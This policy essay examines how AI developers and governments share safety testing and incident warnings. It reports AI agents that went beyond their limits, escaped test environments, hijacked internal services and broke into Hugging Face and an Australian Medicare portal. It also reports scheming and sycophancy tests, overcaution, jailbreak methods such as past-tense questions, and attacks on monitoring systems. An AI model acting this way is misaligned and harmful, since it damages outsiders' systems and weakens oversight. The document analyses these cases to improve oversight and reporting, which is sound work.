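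To test resistance to jailbreaks, OpenAI asked each model 60 forbidden questions, disguised in about 20 ways. Claude's most common weakness was questions in the past tense, such as how people once did something harmful. Claude scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but when OpenAI's staff read the raw outputs, they attributed most of the gap to errors by their automatic grader. Without those outputs, OpenAI would have published a difference that was mostly grading error. In one case, a landlord asked for a polite way to turn away disabled tenants. Opus listed lawful ways to screen applicants and explained the duties of fair housing law, but the grader marked the answer as a failure.

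OpenAI also tested for *scheming*, such as lying to a supervisor or falsely claiming to have finished an impossible programming task. It had built 13 staged situations with Apollo Research, a non-profit that studies deceptive AI, and it ran each one 100 times. The two companies' models had almost the same average rates. But an average doesn't show how scheming is spread across situations. A model that schemes every time in one situation and never in the other twelve averages 7.7 percent, and so does a model that schemes 7.7 percent of the time in all 13. OpenAI therefore also counted the situations in which each model never or rarely schemed.

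Anthropic used one version of Claude to play the users in about 1,250 long conversations and another to score the results, usually without information about which model it was judging. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with bombs, drugs and terrorist attacks, often after a simple request, when their instructions encouraged them to cooperate. o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better. o3 was overcautious in about 4 percent of conversations, compared with less than 1 percent for Sonnet. Every model except o3 showed some *sycophancy*, or excessive agreement with the user.

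These figures don't support a ranking of the two companies, as both warned. Anthropic had built its test software for Claude, which is almost certainly why GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6 percent of conversations. The software also couldn't carry a model's private reasoning from one turn to the next. OpenAI had developed many of its tests by looking for weaknesses in its own models, which puts those models at a disadvantage. A neutral tester could remove some of this bias, but would know each model less well than its maker does.

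It is hard to tell what the exercise changed. OpenAI pointed to GPT-5, which had less sycophancy and hallucination and more resistance to misuse. But it launched GPT-5 in early August, about a month after the tests, so most of the work on the model must have come before them. Bowman and colleagues reported significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy in Claude Opus 4.1. Neither company credited a particular improvement to the other's results, though Anthropic said the work had helped it improve its tests, and it released several of them for others to use.

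The two companies don't appear to have published a second exchange. Anthropic had expected such exercises to remain a small part of its testing because they take a lot of organising and skill with unfamiliar models. It thought publishing tests for anyone to run would reach more people. Published tests can't entirely replace an exchange, since a rival can train on them and outsiders can't switch off a developer's filters. A second exchange would be most useful on unreleased models, because the developer could still delay the launch. The companies could reduce the legal risk by having an outside tester hold the models and the launch dates.

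### Government testers in Washington and London

Government testers already get access to some AI models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic made agreements with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024 and have since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. The tests focus on hacking, biology and chemical weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

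Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST. Their agreements with CAISI also allow tests in classified settings, where officials can ask questions that would themselves reveal secrets.

CAISI can't employ an expert on every weapon, so it draws on experts from other agencies through a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). The taskforce began in November 2024 with members from the Pentagon (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. Its members comment on CAISI's work, and evaluators from across government may join the tests. This helps with the gap in biology described earlier, because a virologist can judge whether a model's answer is dangerous, but TRAINS doesn't make any official responsible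 for acting on that judgment.

CAISI has also had outside help with test questions. Scale AI kept the data for their DualChem chemistry test out of circulation because models learn tests that spread widely. Models got about 50 percent of the questions right, and the best got about 67 percent, according to FedScoop.

Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI's predecessor tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet together before its release in 2024, and OpenAI's o1 soon afterwards. Each ran its own tests and shared its findings with the other. In the Claude test, the American team found that publicly known jailbreaks usually got past the model's built-in safeguards.

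Joint testing in 2025 provided some of the best evidence that such testing leads to repairs. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The flaws looked harmless because of other protections, but CAISI combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let a stranger control the computer and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

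The British institute attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen reports. OpenAI had given it versions of its models that did not refuse requests and let it read the reasoning of its misuse-monitoring system. Working with Anthropic, the two institutes found a way around a set of filters, and the problem was serious enough that the company redesigned them. In each case, the testers had more access than customers have, and the developer's engineers were ready to respond.

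Both companies described these successes themselves, and they had less reason to describe failures. CAISI could once have supplied the missing information, but it has stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August 2026, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Outsiders cannot count how many of the 40 evaluations led to a repair. The two governments will also find it harder to test models together now that the US government wants to examine each new model before its allies do.

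### The classifier for nuclear-weapons questions

Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after American nuclear weapons, is a clear case of two bodies with complementary halves of a problem. Anthropic had the model and didn't know which answers would help a bomb-maker. The NNSA knew but couldn't publish a list of the secrets to watch for. They divided the work like this:

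1. Anthropic put a version of Claude on a secure government system, and NNSA specialists spent about a year probing what it knew.
2. The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that separate questions about building weapons from questions about nuclear power, medicine or policy. It kept the list's secrecy level low enough for Anthropic's engineers to use it.
3. Anthropic turned the list into a *classifier*, a program that reads a conversation and estimates whether it is dangerous.
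4. Anthropic tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts and adjusted it where its verdicts were wrong. Artificial prompts avoided exposing customers' conversations or the NNSA's secret questions.

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier had flagged 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones.

A classifier can score perfectly on a small test and still raise many false alarms in use. On a test of 100 harmless prompts, a classifier that wrongly flags 3 percent of such prompts has about a 5 percent chance of making no mistakes (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). If 10,000 people a day asked harmless questions about reactors or radiotherapy, it would flag about 300 of them. Anthropic's actual classifier did raise false alarms when the company ran it on part of Claude's traffic, for example when news from the Middle East prompted many harmless questions. A second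 program that looked at several conversations together helped identify these false alarms.

The danger from the classifier's 5.2 percent miss rate depends on what happens after a detection. If misses were independent, someone who needed answers in five separate conversations would escape notice in all five less than once in a million attempts. They aren't independent, because a disguise that fools the classifier once will probably fool it again, so testers should keep looking for disguises after launch. The classifier did catch Anthropic's own testers when they sent harmful prompts without knowing it was running.

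Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, doubted that probing Claude could show much if Claude had never learned any nuclear secrets. Her objection applies more to the year of probing than to the classifier, which looks for a user's intentions as well as secret facts. Outsiders still can't check whether the NNSA's list is complete.

The arrangement also suits other subjects where the government holds secret information. A health agency could write warning signs for pathogens, and one list could serve every developer. Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum for that reason. Such work also requires a working relationship between the government and the developer. Tom's Hardware reported that President Trump and his defense secretary had outlined a six-month phase-out of government use of Anthropic's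 tools in spring 2026, which could interrupt testing unrelated to their dispute with the company.

### Papers with authors from several companies

Researchers can also work together without exchanging models. In July 2025 about 40 people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Britain's AI Security Institute and elsewhere published a joint paper on *chain of thought*, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. They argued that reading it is a useful but fragile way to catch a model that intends to misbehave, since future training could make the reasoning a less accurate account of how the model reaches its answer. They asked developers to consider this risk when deciding how to train models.

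Authors from competing companies make such a warning harder to dismiss as one company's marketing. They can also be blunt about everyone's work. That October, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and similar tricks. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, though the inventors of most had reported that attacks almost never succeeded.

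Papers like these cost little to produce, and anyone can read them, including developers outside any forum. But they have two weaknesses as a way of coordinating. Each employer has to approve what its staff publish, so the most sensitive results tend to stay out. The researchers also speak only for themselves, so a company is free to ignore a recommendation its own staff signed.

### Joint research funds

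The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund pays outside researchers to study the risks of frontier models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists started it in October 2023 with more than $10 million. That is about as much as CAISI now gets in one year, and far less than any of the companies spends on training.

Pooling the money makes researchers less dependent on any one company. If a university team embarrasses Google, for example, the fund still has other donors. But the companies as a group may prefer some subjects to others, and a grant doesn't give researchers more access to the models. A team limited to public models with every filter on will miss much of what the government testers found.

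Britain's AI Security Institute, a public body, runs a fund with a different design, the Alignment Project, which began in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, philanthropists, and companies including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. The fund offers computing power and advice from the institute's staff as well as money. The Frontier Model Forum could improve its own fund at little cost if its members promised each grant-holder a version of a model without filters, along with permission to publish.

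### Evaluators inside the company

Most outside evaluators get much less than that. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that these evaluators often have limited access, information and time. The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access on September 12, 2026. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would do so too, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

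On October 15, Anthropic began giving six people from METR internal access. They have company laptops, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR's review of Anthropic's research speed was a separate project.

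NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access:

| Tier | What evaluators see | What they may publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | What they need for one narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More information | Anything, apart from redactions that they may challenge in public |
| Third | Roughly what an employee sees | Much the same as in the second tier |

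METR is in the third tier, so Anthropic can't veto its conclusions. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio is in the first, where it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has good reason to check such a review for hazardous details. But the first tier also lets it block conclusions, on the subject where the public most needs a second opinion. The second tier's rules would already protect the details. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio broader rights after this review.

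An outside researcher working inside a laboratory can notice things that no test of a finished model would reveal, such as a warning that managers overruled. Even a short visit can be useful. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misbehaviour. They found several new weaknesses.

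### Independence from the developer

Anthropic compared METR's team to the inspectors that regulators station permanently in large banks. The access is similar, but a bank inspector works for a government that can punish the bank, and the bank can't remove the inspector. AI developers choose their evaluators and can restrict their access or stop using them, as the Associated Press noted. Days before the METR announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish.

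METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access and free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Refusing fees removes the most direct pressure, but METR is known for its access to the leading companies and would lose a lot if one of them withdrew it. The six people who share an office with the staff they assess may also come to adopt that staff's views. METR's conduct so far is reassuring, since within weeks of moving in it said publicly that Anthropic had understated how fast its research was accelerating.

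An independent evaluator also needs somebody to act on its findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) collected 1,120 findings from 449 outside evaluations of frontier models. It classed 211 as possible safety hazards by the standards of developers' own safety policies, and 179 findings met its preset criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179, or 86 percent, the company had published no specific response that it linked to the finding. Of the 211 possible hazards, 40 had some documented effect on policy, which included binding action in only one case.

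Developers surely fixed some of those problems without announcing it, so 86 percent overestimates the share they ignored. A company may also have disagreed with a finding for good reasons. But if the developer doesn't respond, the evaluator can't tell whether it fixed the problem or ignored it, and so doesn't know whether to test again. A contract could require the developer to respond to each serious finding within 30 days by fixing the problem, disputing the finding or accepting the risk, and to let the evaluator publish which of these it chose.

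Evaluators with more access to a developer's systems usually depend more on the developer, as long as it grants that access as a favour. Developers can reduce this dependence without waiting for a law. They could choose evaluators from a list drawn up by someone else, sign contracts for at least two years, and give up the right to end a contract because of an unwelcome finding. Evaluators could bar their staff from taking a job at the developer for a year after leaving. The contract should also let the evaluator show any redacted passage about a serious danger to a named government official with the right clearance, so that the developer can keep the information from its rivals without keeping it from everyone who could respond.

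## Telling the others when something goes wrong

Tests and training runs can themselves cause accidents, and the people affected may never have heard of the model involved. In two cases in 2026, OpenAI's models went beyond the limits the company had set for them during internal work and entered outsiders' systems, in one case those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in the other those of the Australian government. OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day of suspecting its own models, but the Australian government only heard 83 days after the event.

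It helps to divide such a delay into four parts:

- *Detection* lasts from the event until the responsible company notices it.
- *Notice* lasts from then until the company tells the victim.
- *Delivery* lasts until the message reaches someone who can act on it.
- *Action* lasts until that person does something, such as taking a faulty system offline.

A developer's monitoring team controls how long it takes to detect an incident, and its managers and lawyers control how long it then takes to send a notice. How soon the recipient reads the notice depends on which address the sender picks and how often the recipient checks it. Legal deadlines mostly shorten the time between detection and sending, because they start when the company discovers the incident.

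### The Medicare statistics portal

Medicare, the Australian public health insurance scheme run by Services Australia, has a website that gives researchers aggregate statistics. An internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model got into the site while researching medical spending and took both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records.

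In November the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. Information Age, a magazine of the Australian Computer Society, used them to reconstruct the sequence:

| Australian Eastern time | What happened | Days since entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 19, 4 to 5 am | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
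| September 10, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | 83 |
| September 11, 2.12 pm | Security staff find the email | 84 |
| September 15, 6 pm | The agency takes the portal offline | 88 |
| September 19 | The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |

An earlier article in Information Age dates the entry to June 18, probably because it was still June 18 in San Francisco.

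Detection took at most 54 days, because OpenAI had recorded the incident by then but may have noticed it earlier. The company has said it learned of the breach only in August, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Detection therefore took between 43 and 54 days, and notice took the rest of the 83 days, between 29 and 40.

OpenAI found the incident by searching old records of "billions" of test and training runs, a review it began after the Hugging Face intrusion, and might never have noticed it otherwise. It then waited four weeks or more to send the email, which is harder to excuse. A search that large probably turned up many cases that needed checking, but OpenAI already knew whose website this was and could have sent a short warning while it checked the rest.

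OpenAI's email went to an address where members of the public report security flaws, and nobody read it for almost 36 hours. Staff checked that inbox once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The email was about a "security vulnerability", a phrase that suggests a researcher has found a flaw, although OpenAI did explain in the text that a model had used it.

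After the weekend, the agency began checking on Monday whether the flaw was real, and on Tuesday its own testers helped confirm that it was. The agency rated the impact as low, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency) at 5.26 pm and took the portal offline about half an hour later. It acted just over four days after the first reading.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government and had done so in an unacceptable way. He was right, but his own government was responsible for the last nine days of the delay. On September 19 a ministerial adviser asked whether the agency had brought in the AI Safety Institute, "as we will get asked when they were advised". It had not, and the agency's security chief said his staff had concentrated on verifying the flaw and limiting the damage.

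That order of work is reasonable for a small intrusion, and a prime minister doesn't need to hear about every software flaw. The institute's absence mattered more, because its specialists could have asked OpenAI straight away what else the agent had visited. The government later looked into contacts with three other Australian websites, and those contacts turned out to be normal. Services Australia also had reason to improve its incident handling, since it had agreed to ten recommendations after an audit on that subject by ANAO, the national audit office.

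If August 12 is the date of detection, about 59 percent of the 92 days passed before OpenAI knew, 32 percent between its discovery and the email, and 10 percent inside the government. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.) A deadline for notice would not shorten the largest part, the time before OpenAI knew.

### Hugging Face and OpenAI each held half the evidence

Hugging Face detected its intruder without OpenAI's help. On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that AI agents had broken into part of the company's systems over a weekend. The company had shut them out, started replacing stolen credentials and told law enforcement. It had a log of more than 17,000 events but did not know which model was responsible.

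OpenAI had the models and the records of what they had been doing, but Fortune (2026) reported that it was unaware of the intrusion. The technical report that OpenAI published on August 26 shows how the two halves came together:

- On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.
- On July 19, an alert drew OpenAI's security team to strange activity on its own network. Nobody yet connected it with Hugging Face.
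- On July 20, the team found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Its investigators had also come across the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.
- On July 21, OpenAI announced publicly that its models were responsible.

The agents had first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's production systems on July 11, so OpenAI took nine days to recognise its part. Notice and delivery then took less than a day, but Hugging Face had already acted.

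Matching the traces earlier would still have helped. The agents worked inside OpenAI's own network from July 13 to July 19, and on the last day they gained full control of a research cluster. If Hugging Face had sent every large developer a private list of traces on July 16, including the server name and the storage account, OpenAI could have searched its records and perhaps stopped the agents three days sooner. But Hugging Face had no obvious channel for such a list. It didn't belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and publishing the list would have shown the attacker what investigators had found.

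OpenAI also had its own warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, an alert led responders to one of the hacking tests, and the on-call staff advised that it could continue. Late on July 4, an internal service broke down, and the next day the security team found that agents had taken control of it. The team rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed on July 7. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message exchange in May or understand its importance.

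The problem of getting warnings to the right people also existed inside OpenAI. Nearly eight weeks passed between the observation in May and the alert on July 19, and the people who decided whether to restart the tests had not seen the early signs. OpenAI concedes that some of these signs could have triggered an earlier response. Under its new rules, monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes, and the responsible teams should pause a model's work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI is also writing down who may stop a test and who coordinates notices to affected outsiders.

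OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate with hindsight and tuned the monitors it used in its review to the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. The next incident may look different. An independent check is hard to find because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. Their 91 pages therefore leave out the warnings of May and June and the notice to Hugging Face.

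In an update on July 28, OpenAI (2026) said the models had also used four accounts on four services other than Hugging Face during the incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. It was still notifying the owners of those services. They waited longer to be told than Hugging Face did, although OpenAI had seen no evidence of wider damage to their services.

### Whether other developers were warned

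Anthropic, Meta and other developers run similar tests, so they needed to hear about this too. OpenAI has described its notices to Hugging Face, to the maker of the software its agents had attacked and to the owners of other affected services. It is unclear whether OpenAI also privately warned rival developers before July 21. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement would have allowed such a warning but did not require one.

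A Reuters story carried by CTech reported that, by the end of July, OpenAI had found more cases of its agents breaking out of their test environments and Anthropic was reporting similar ones. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* adds Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and says all three companies reported their incidents months later. OpenAI separately disclosed that two outside testers had found its models reaching the public internet during the testers' own hacking tests. By then, at least half a dozen organisations had seen a similar problem.

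In late May, OpenAI would have needed only about three sentences to warn others privately that agents had got out of a test environment and that they should check their old records. The warning could have prevented a rival's incident only if that incident had not already happened. Otherwise, it could still have led to the incident's discovery sooner, which matters because a victim can't repair a break-in it doesn't know about. OpenAI's own public announcement led to such a discovery at OpenAI, whose review after the Hugging Face incident uncovered the Medicare case.

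On September 16 OpenAI published a procedure for future disclosures, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. *Misalignment* here means behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee can flag a case, and staff then put it on one of three tracks. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the tracks allow six business days for cases that are ready to publish and 12 for those that need a minor investigation, with no fixed date for complex ones.

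The complex track has no deadline, and it includes cases in which OpenAI may need to notify an outsider. A break-in like the one in Australia would probably go there, which would leave no deadline for incidents with victims. OpenAI should set a separate, much shorter deadline for telling a victim, whatever it decides about publication.

The framework is still an improvement. OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc" and that it had often held cases to report several together, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Along with the framework, it published six cases, including one from October 2025, about eleven months earlier. The Medicare break-in was not among them, though OpenAI had emailed Services Australia six days before publishing them.

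### The warning that did not reach Three Mile Island

The nuclear industry's most expensive failure to share a warning followed an incident that operators had caught in time. On September 24, 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. Because of a misleading gauge reading, the operators believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. After about 20 minutes they realised what was wrong and closed a second valve to stop the leak. The reactor was running at only 9 percent power, and the event had no serious consequences.

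Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) both investigated the event. *The Need for Change* (1979), the report of a presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny, traced what happened to their findings. In January 1978 an NRC official pointed out that operators could be misled in this way. In February a Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned colleagues that at full power the same mistake would quite possibly have uncovered the reactor's core and damaged its fuel. He proposed giving operators clearer instructions, but the proposal stalled between departments, and neither the company nor the NRC told the plants what to do differently.

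On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, another Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The reactor was running at nearly full power. The operators misread the same kind of gauge and cut back the emergency cooling water. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

The fault at Davis-Besse took 20 minutes to detect, but 550 days later the warning had still not reached a control room in another state. The engineers who understood the danger reported it to their own superiors, and nobody had the job of making sure the warning got to that control room. After the accident, plant owners began reviewing one another's work.

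Davis-Besse also shows why the harm an event causes is a poor guide to who should hear about it. The reactor happened to be at low power, so anyone who rated the event by its results would have called it minor. Similarly, Services Australia gave the Medicare intrusion a low rating because the agent had found statistics and file names. An agent that behaved the same way could have got into a system full of patients' records. A recipient should rate an incident twice, once for the damage it did and once for the damage the same failure could do elsewhere. The second rating should determine whether other organisations get a warning.

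### What the law requires

Existing rules mostly use the first rating. The table gives the main duties and promises as they stood at the beginning of December 2026.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Hugging Face? | Medicare portal? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls and so materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police | Arguable | Very unlikely |
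| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 1, 2027 | Much the same as in California | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Too early; otherwise arguable | Too early; otherwise very unlikely |
| EU code of practice | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Probably | Unlikely |
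| Australia's Rapid Review (recommendations only) | Misaligned behaviour and hacking by AI agents, among other things | To be set | To be set | Possibly | Yes |
| Australia's planned law | An "incident", still to be defined | "Rapidly", still to be defined | The Australian government | Possibly | Yes, if the definition follows the review |
| Paris Call, a voluntary declaration | A serious incident | None | Presumably the other signatories | Yes | Doubtful |

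Nobody was hurt in either case, which rules out most of California's reporting triggers. The clause on deception might cover the Hugging Face case, since the models got around OpenAI's controls. The clause excludes tests designed to bring out the deceptive behaviour, but this test was designed to bring out hacking, so the exclusion may not apply. OpenAI's lawyers could still argue that getting around a control is different from deceiving the developer.

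SB 53 would not have helped much even if it had covered the Medicare case. Its 15-day deadline, counted from August 12, would have fallen on August 27, two weeks before OpenAI actually sent its email. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on August 15. But in both cases the report would have gone to a US state office, which has no duty to notify the Australian government. These laws mainly require reports to regulators rather than to victims.

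Under EU rules, OpenAI would have had five days to report the incident, from July 20 to July 25. The deadline would have changed little, because OpenAI had already told the public by July 21. It is also unclear whether the rules would fully cover the incident. One of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a commercial model running with reduced safeguards, but most of the activity came from an internal research model, and the rules largely exclude internal models.

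OpenAI has filed at least one European report, about agents that took over a German wiki. The European Commission confirmed in September that it had received the report but would not say when it arrived (Fortune, 2026), so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met its deadline. The deadlines, which are set in days, come from the code, which developers sign voluntarily. The AI Act itself only requires a report "without undue delay", although Fortune attributes the deadlines to it.

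No equivalent US federal law is in force. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23, cites the Hugging Face break-in as an example of the danger. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill's reporting duty applies only to events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The duty would therefore not cover the break-in. Exempting tests makes sense while the effects stay inside the test, since developers provoke bad behaviour there on purpose. The exemption should end once a model interacts with a system whose owner did not agree to take part.

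On November 10, Albanese published the 18 recommendations of Australia's Rapid Review and accepted them all. The third asks the government to "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Others concern changes to criminal law for serious misconduct and legal protection for people who report incidents. Services Australia was one of the agencies that carried out the review. The government did not publish the findings, so outsiders can't tell whether they criticized the government's handling of the incident over those nine days as strongly as ministers criticized OpenAI.

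On the same day, the government announced a law that would go further than "consider" by requiring frontier AI companies operating in Australia to report incidents, maintain security controls during development as well as use, and let outsiders evaluate their models. A new regulator, with technical advice from the AI Safety Institute, could impose "significant penalties". The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists what is still undecided, including which companies the law will cover, what counts as an incident and what "rapidly" means.

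OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a reporting law, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone. Their support commits them to little until someone defines the law's terms. The most important thing to define is whether an event has to cause harm to count as an incident.

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. The agreement sets no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, France and Canada, but not Google, Meta or the United States. An alert about a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might therefore not reach Google and Meta, two of the developers most likely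 to have the same problem.

None of these rules would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the Medicare incident. A deadline that starts at discovery gives a careless company a small advantage, because it doesn't have to report incidents it never looks for. Australia's planned duty to maintain security controls during development could help if the regulator interprets it as a duty to monitor what models do.

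### Fast notice and accurate notice

A company that reports within a day will get some things wrong. OpenAI's announcement of July 21 referred to a "pre-release model", but a week later the company explained that it had never intended to release the model. The same update added the four accounts on other services. Hugging Face's disclosure had a bigger gap because the company could not name the model at all, but customers could still follow its advice to replace their access tokens. Both incomplete notices were useful, and correcting them later did no visible harm.

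Waiting seems to have done little to improve accuracy in Australia. OpenAI took at least 29 days to send its email, and Services Australia still spent four days checking the flaw for itself, as any careful recipient would.

However, recipients have to spend time checking each alert. Suppose a government security team needs four days per alert, so it can handle about 90 a year. If ten developers each send it one unconfirmed alert a week, it will receive 520 a year, and within months a report of a real break-in could wait behind dozens of false ones. Developers should therefore alert an outsider when they have evidence that a model entered or tried to enter that outsider's system, and check vaguer suspicions internally before sharing them.

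How much evidence a notice needs also depends on what the recipient will do in response. Taking a statistics website offline for a day inconveniences a few researchers, so a modest suspicion justifies it, but disconnecting a hospital's records can endanger patients. The hospital needs the early call just as much, but the caller should state how sure the developer is, so the hospital can search its logs before it disconnects anything.

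The fear that a safety report will be used in court is even stronger when the notice is early and uncertain. A committee of the Australian parliament recommended extending "limited use" protections, which restrict how the authorities may use what a company volunteers about an incident. The Rapid Review also recommended that the government explore them, but Albanese's announcement of the planned law did not mention them. The protection should cover honest mistakes in a notice, and a company that reports late should lose it.

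Victims sometimes want delay as well. On September 18 the security chief at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. Such a request protects the public before the flaw is fixed, but by then the portal had been offline for three days, and silence mainly gave the government time to prepare its own announcement. Meanwhile, other agencies with similar websites could have learned from the breach. A victim should be able to postpone publication until it has fixed the flaw, up to a set date, but should have no say over private warnings that leave out its name.

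### A model notification plan

The plan below, with proposed time limits, is for a developer whose model may have entered someone else's system. It allows 24 hours to tell the victim, the same as California's limit for imminent danger. OpenAI told Hugging Face in about that time once it had made the connection.

| When | Who | What they do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before testing starts | The developer | Names a notification officer and a deputy, who can send a notice without a lawyer's approval. Collects round-the-clock contacts for national cyber agencies, cloud companies and other developers, and tries each contact every three months |
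| Within 30 minutes of a serious alert | The engineer on duty | Pauses the model unless the alert is clearly false, and saves the records |
| Within 24 hours of evidence that a model entered an outsider's system | The notification officer | Telephones the outsider's security team and its national cyber agency, then sends both a written notice |
| Within 4 hours of the written notice | The recipient | Confirms that a person has read it. If no confirmation comes, the officer asks the national cyber agency to reach the recipient |
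| Within 72 hours of the evidence | The notification officer | Warns other developers and outside testers in general terms, and files any reports the law requires, sooner where the law says so |
| Every week until the case closes | The notification officer | Sends corrections to everyone who received the first notice |
| Within 30 days of the evidence | The developer | Publishes a short account. The victim may postpone this once, by up to 30 days, if the hole is still open |

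The written notice should fit on one page and contain the following:

- A first line that says what happened, such as "Our AI model entered your statistics server without permission on June 18 at 18:30 UTC."
- What the model read, copied, changed or left behind, as far as the developer knows.
- Traces the recipient can look for in its own logs.
- Whether the model is still running, and whether others like it are.
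- What the developer does not yet know, and when it will next write.
- The name and telephone number of someone who can answer questions at any hour.

The general warning to other developers should leave out the victim's name and the method. If another developer needs the method to protect itself, the officer can send it to one named person there after the maker of the faulty software has had a chance to fix it.

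Under this plan, Services Australia would have received a phone call by August 13 instead of an email on September 10. If its staff had then taken as long to check the flaw as they did in September, the portal would have gone offline around August 17, four weeks earlier than it did. Australia's cyber agency would have known from the start, and the AI Safety Institute could have heard from that agency the same day.

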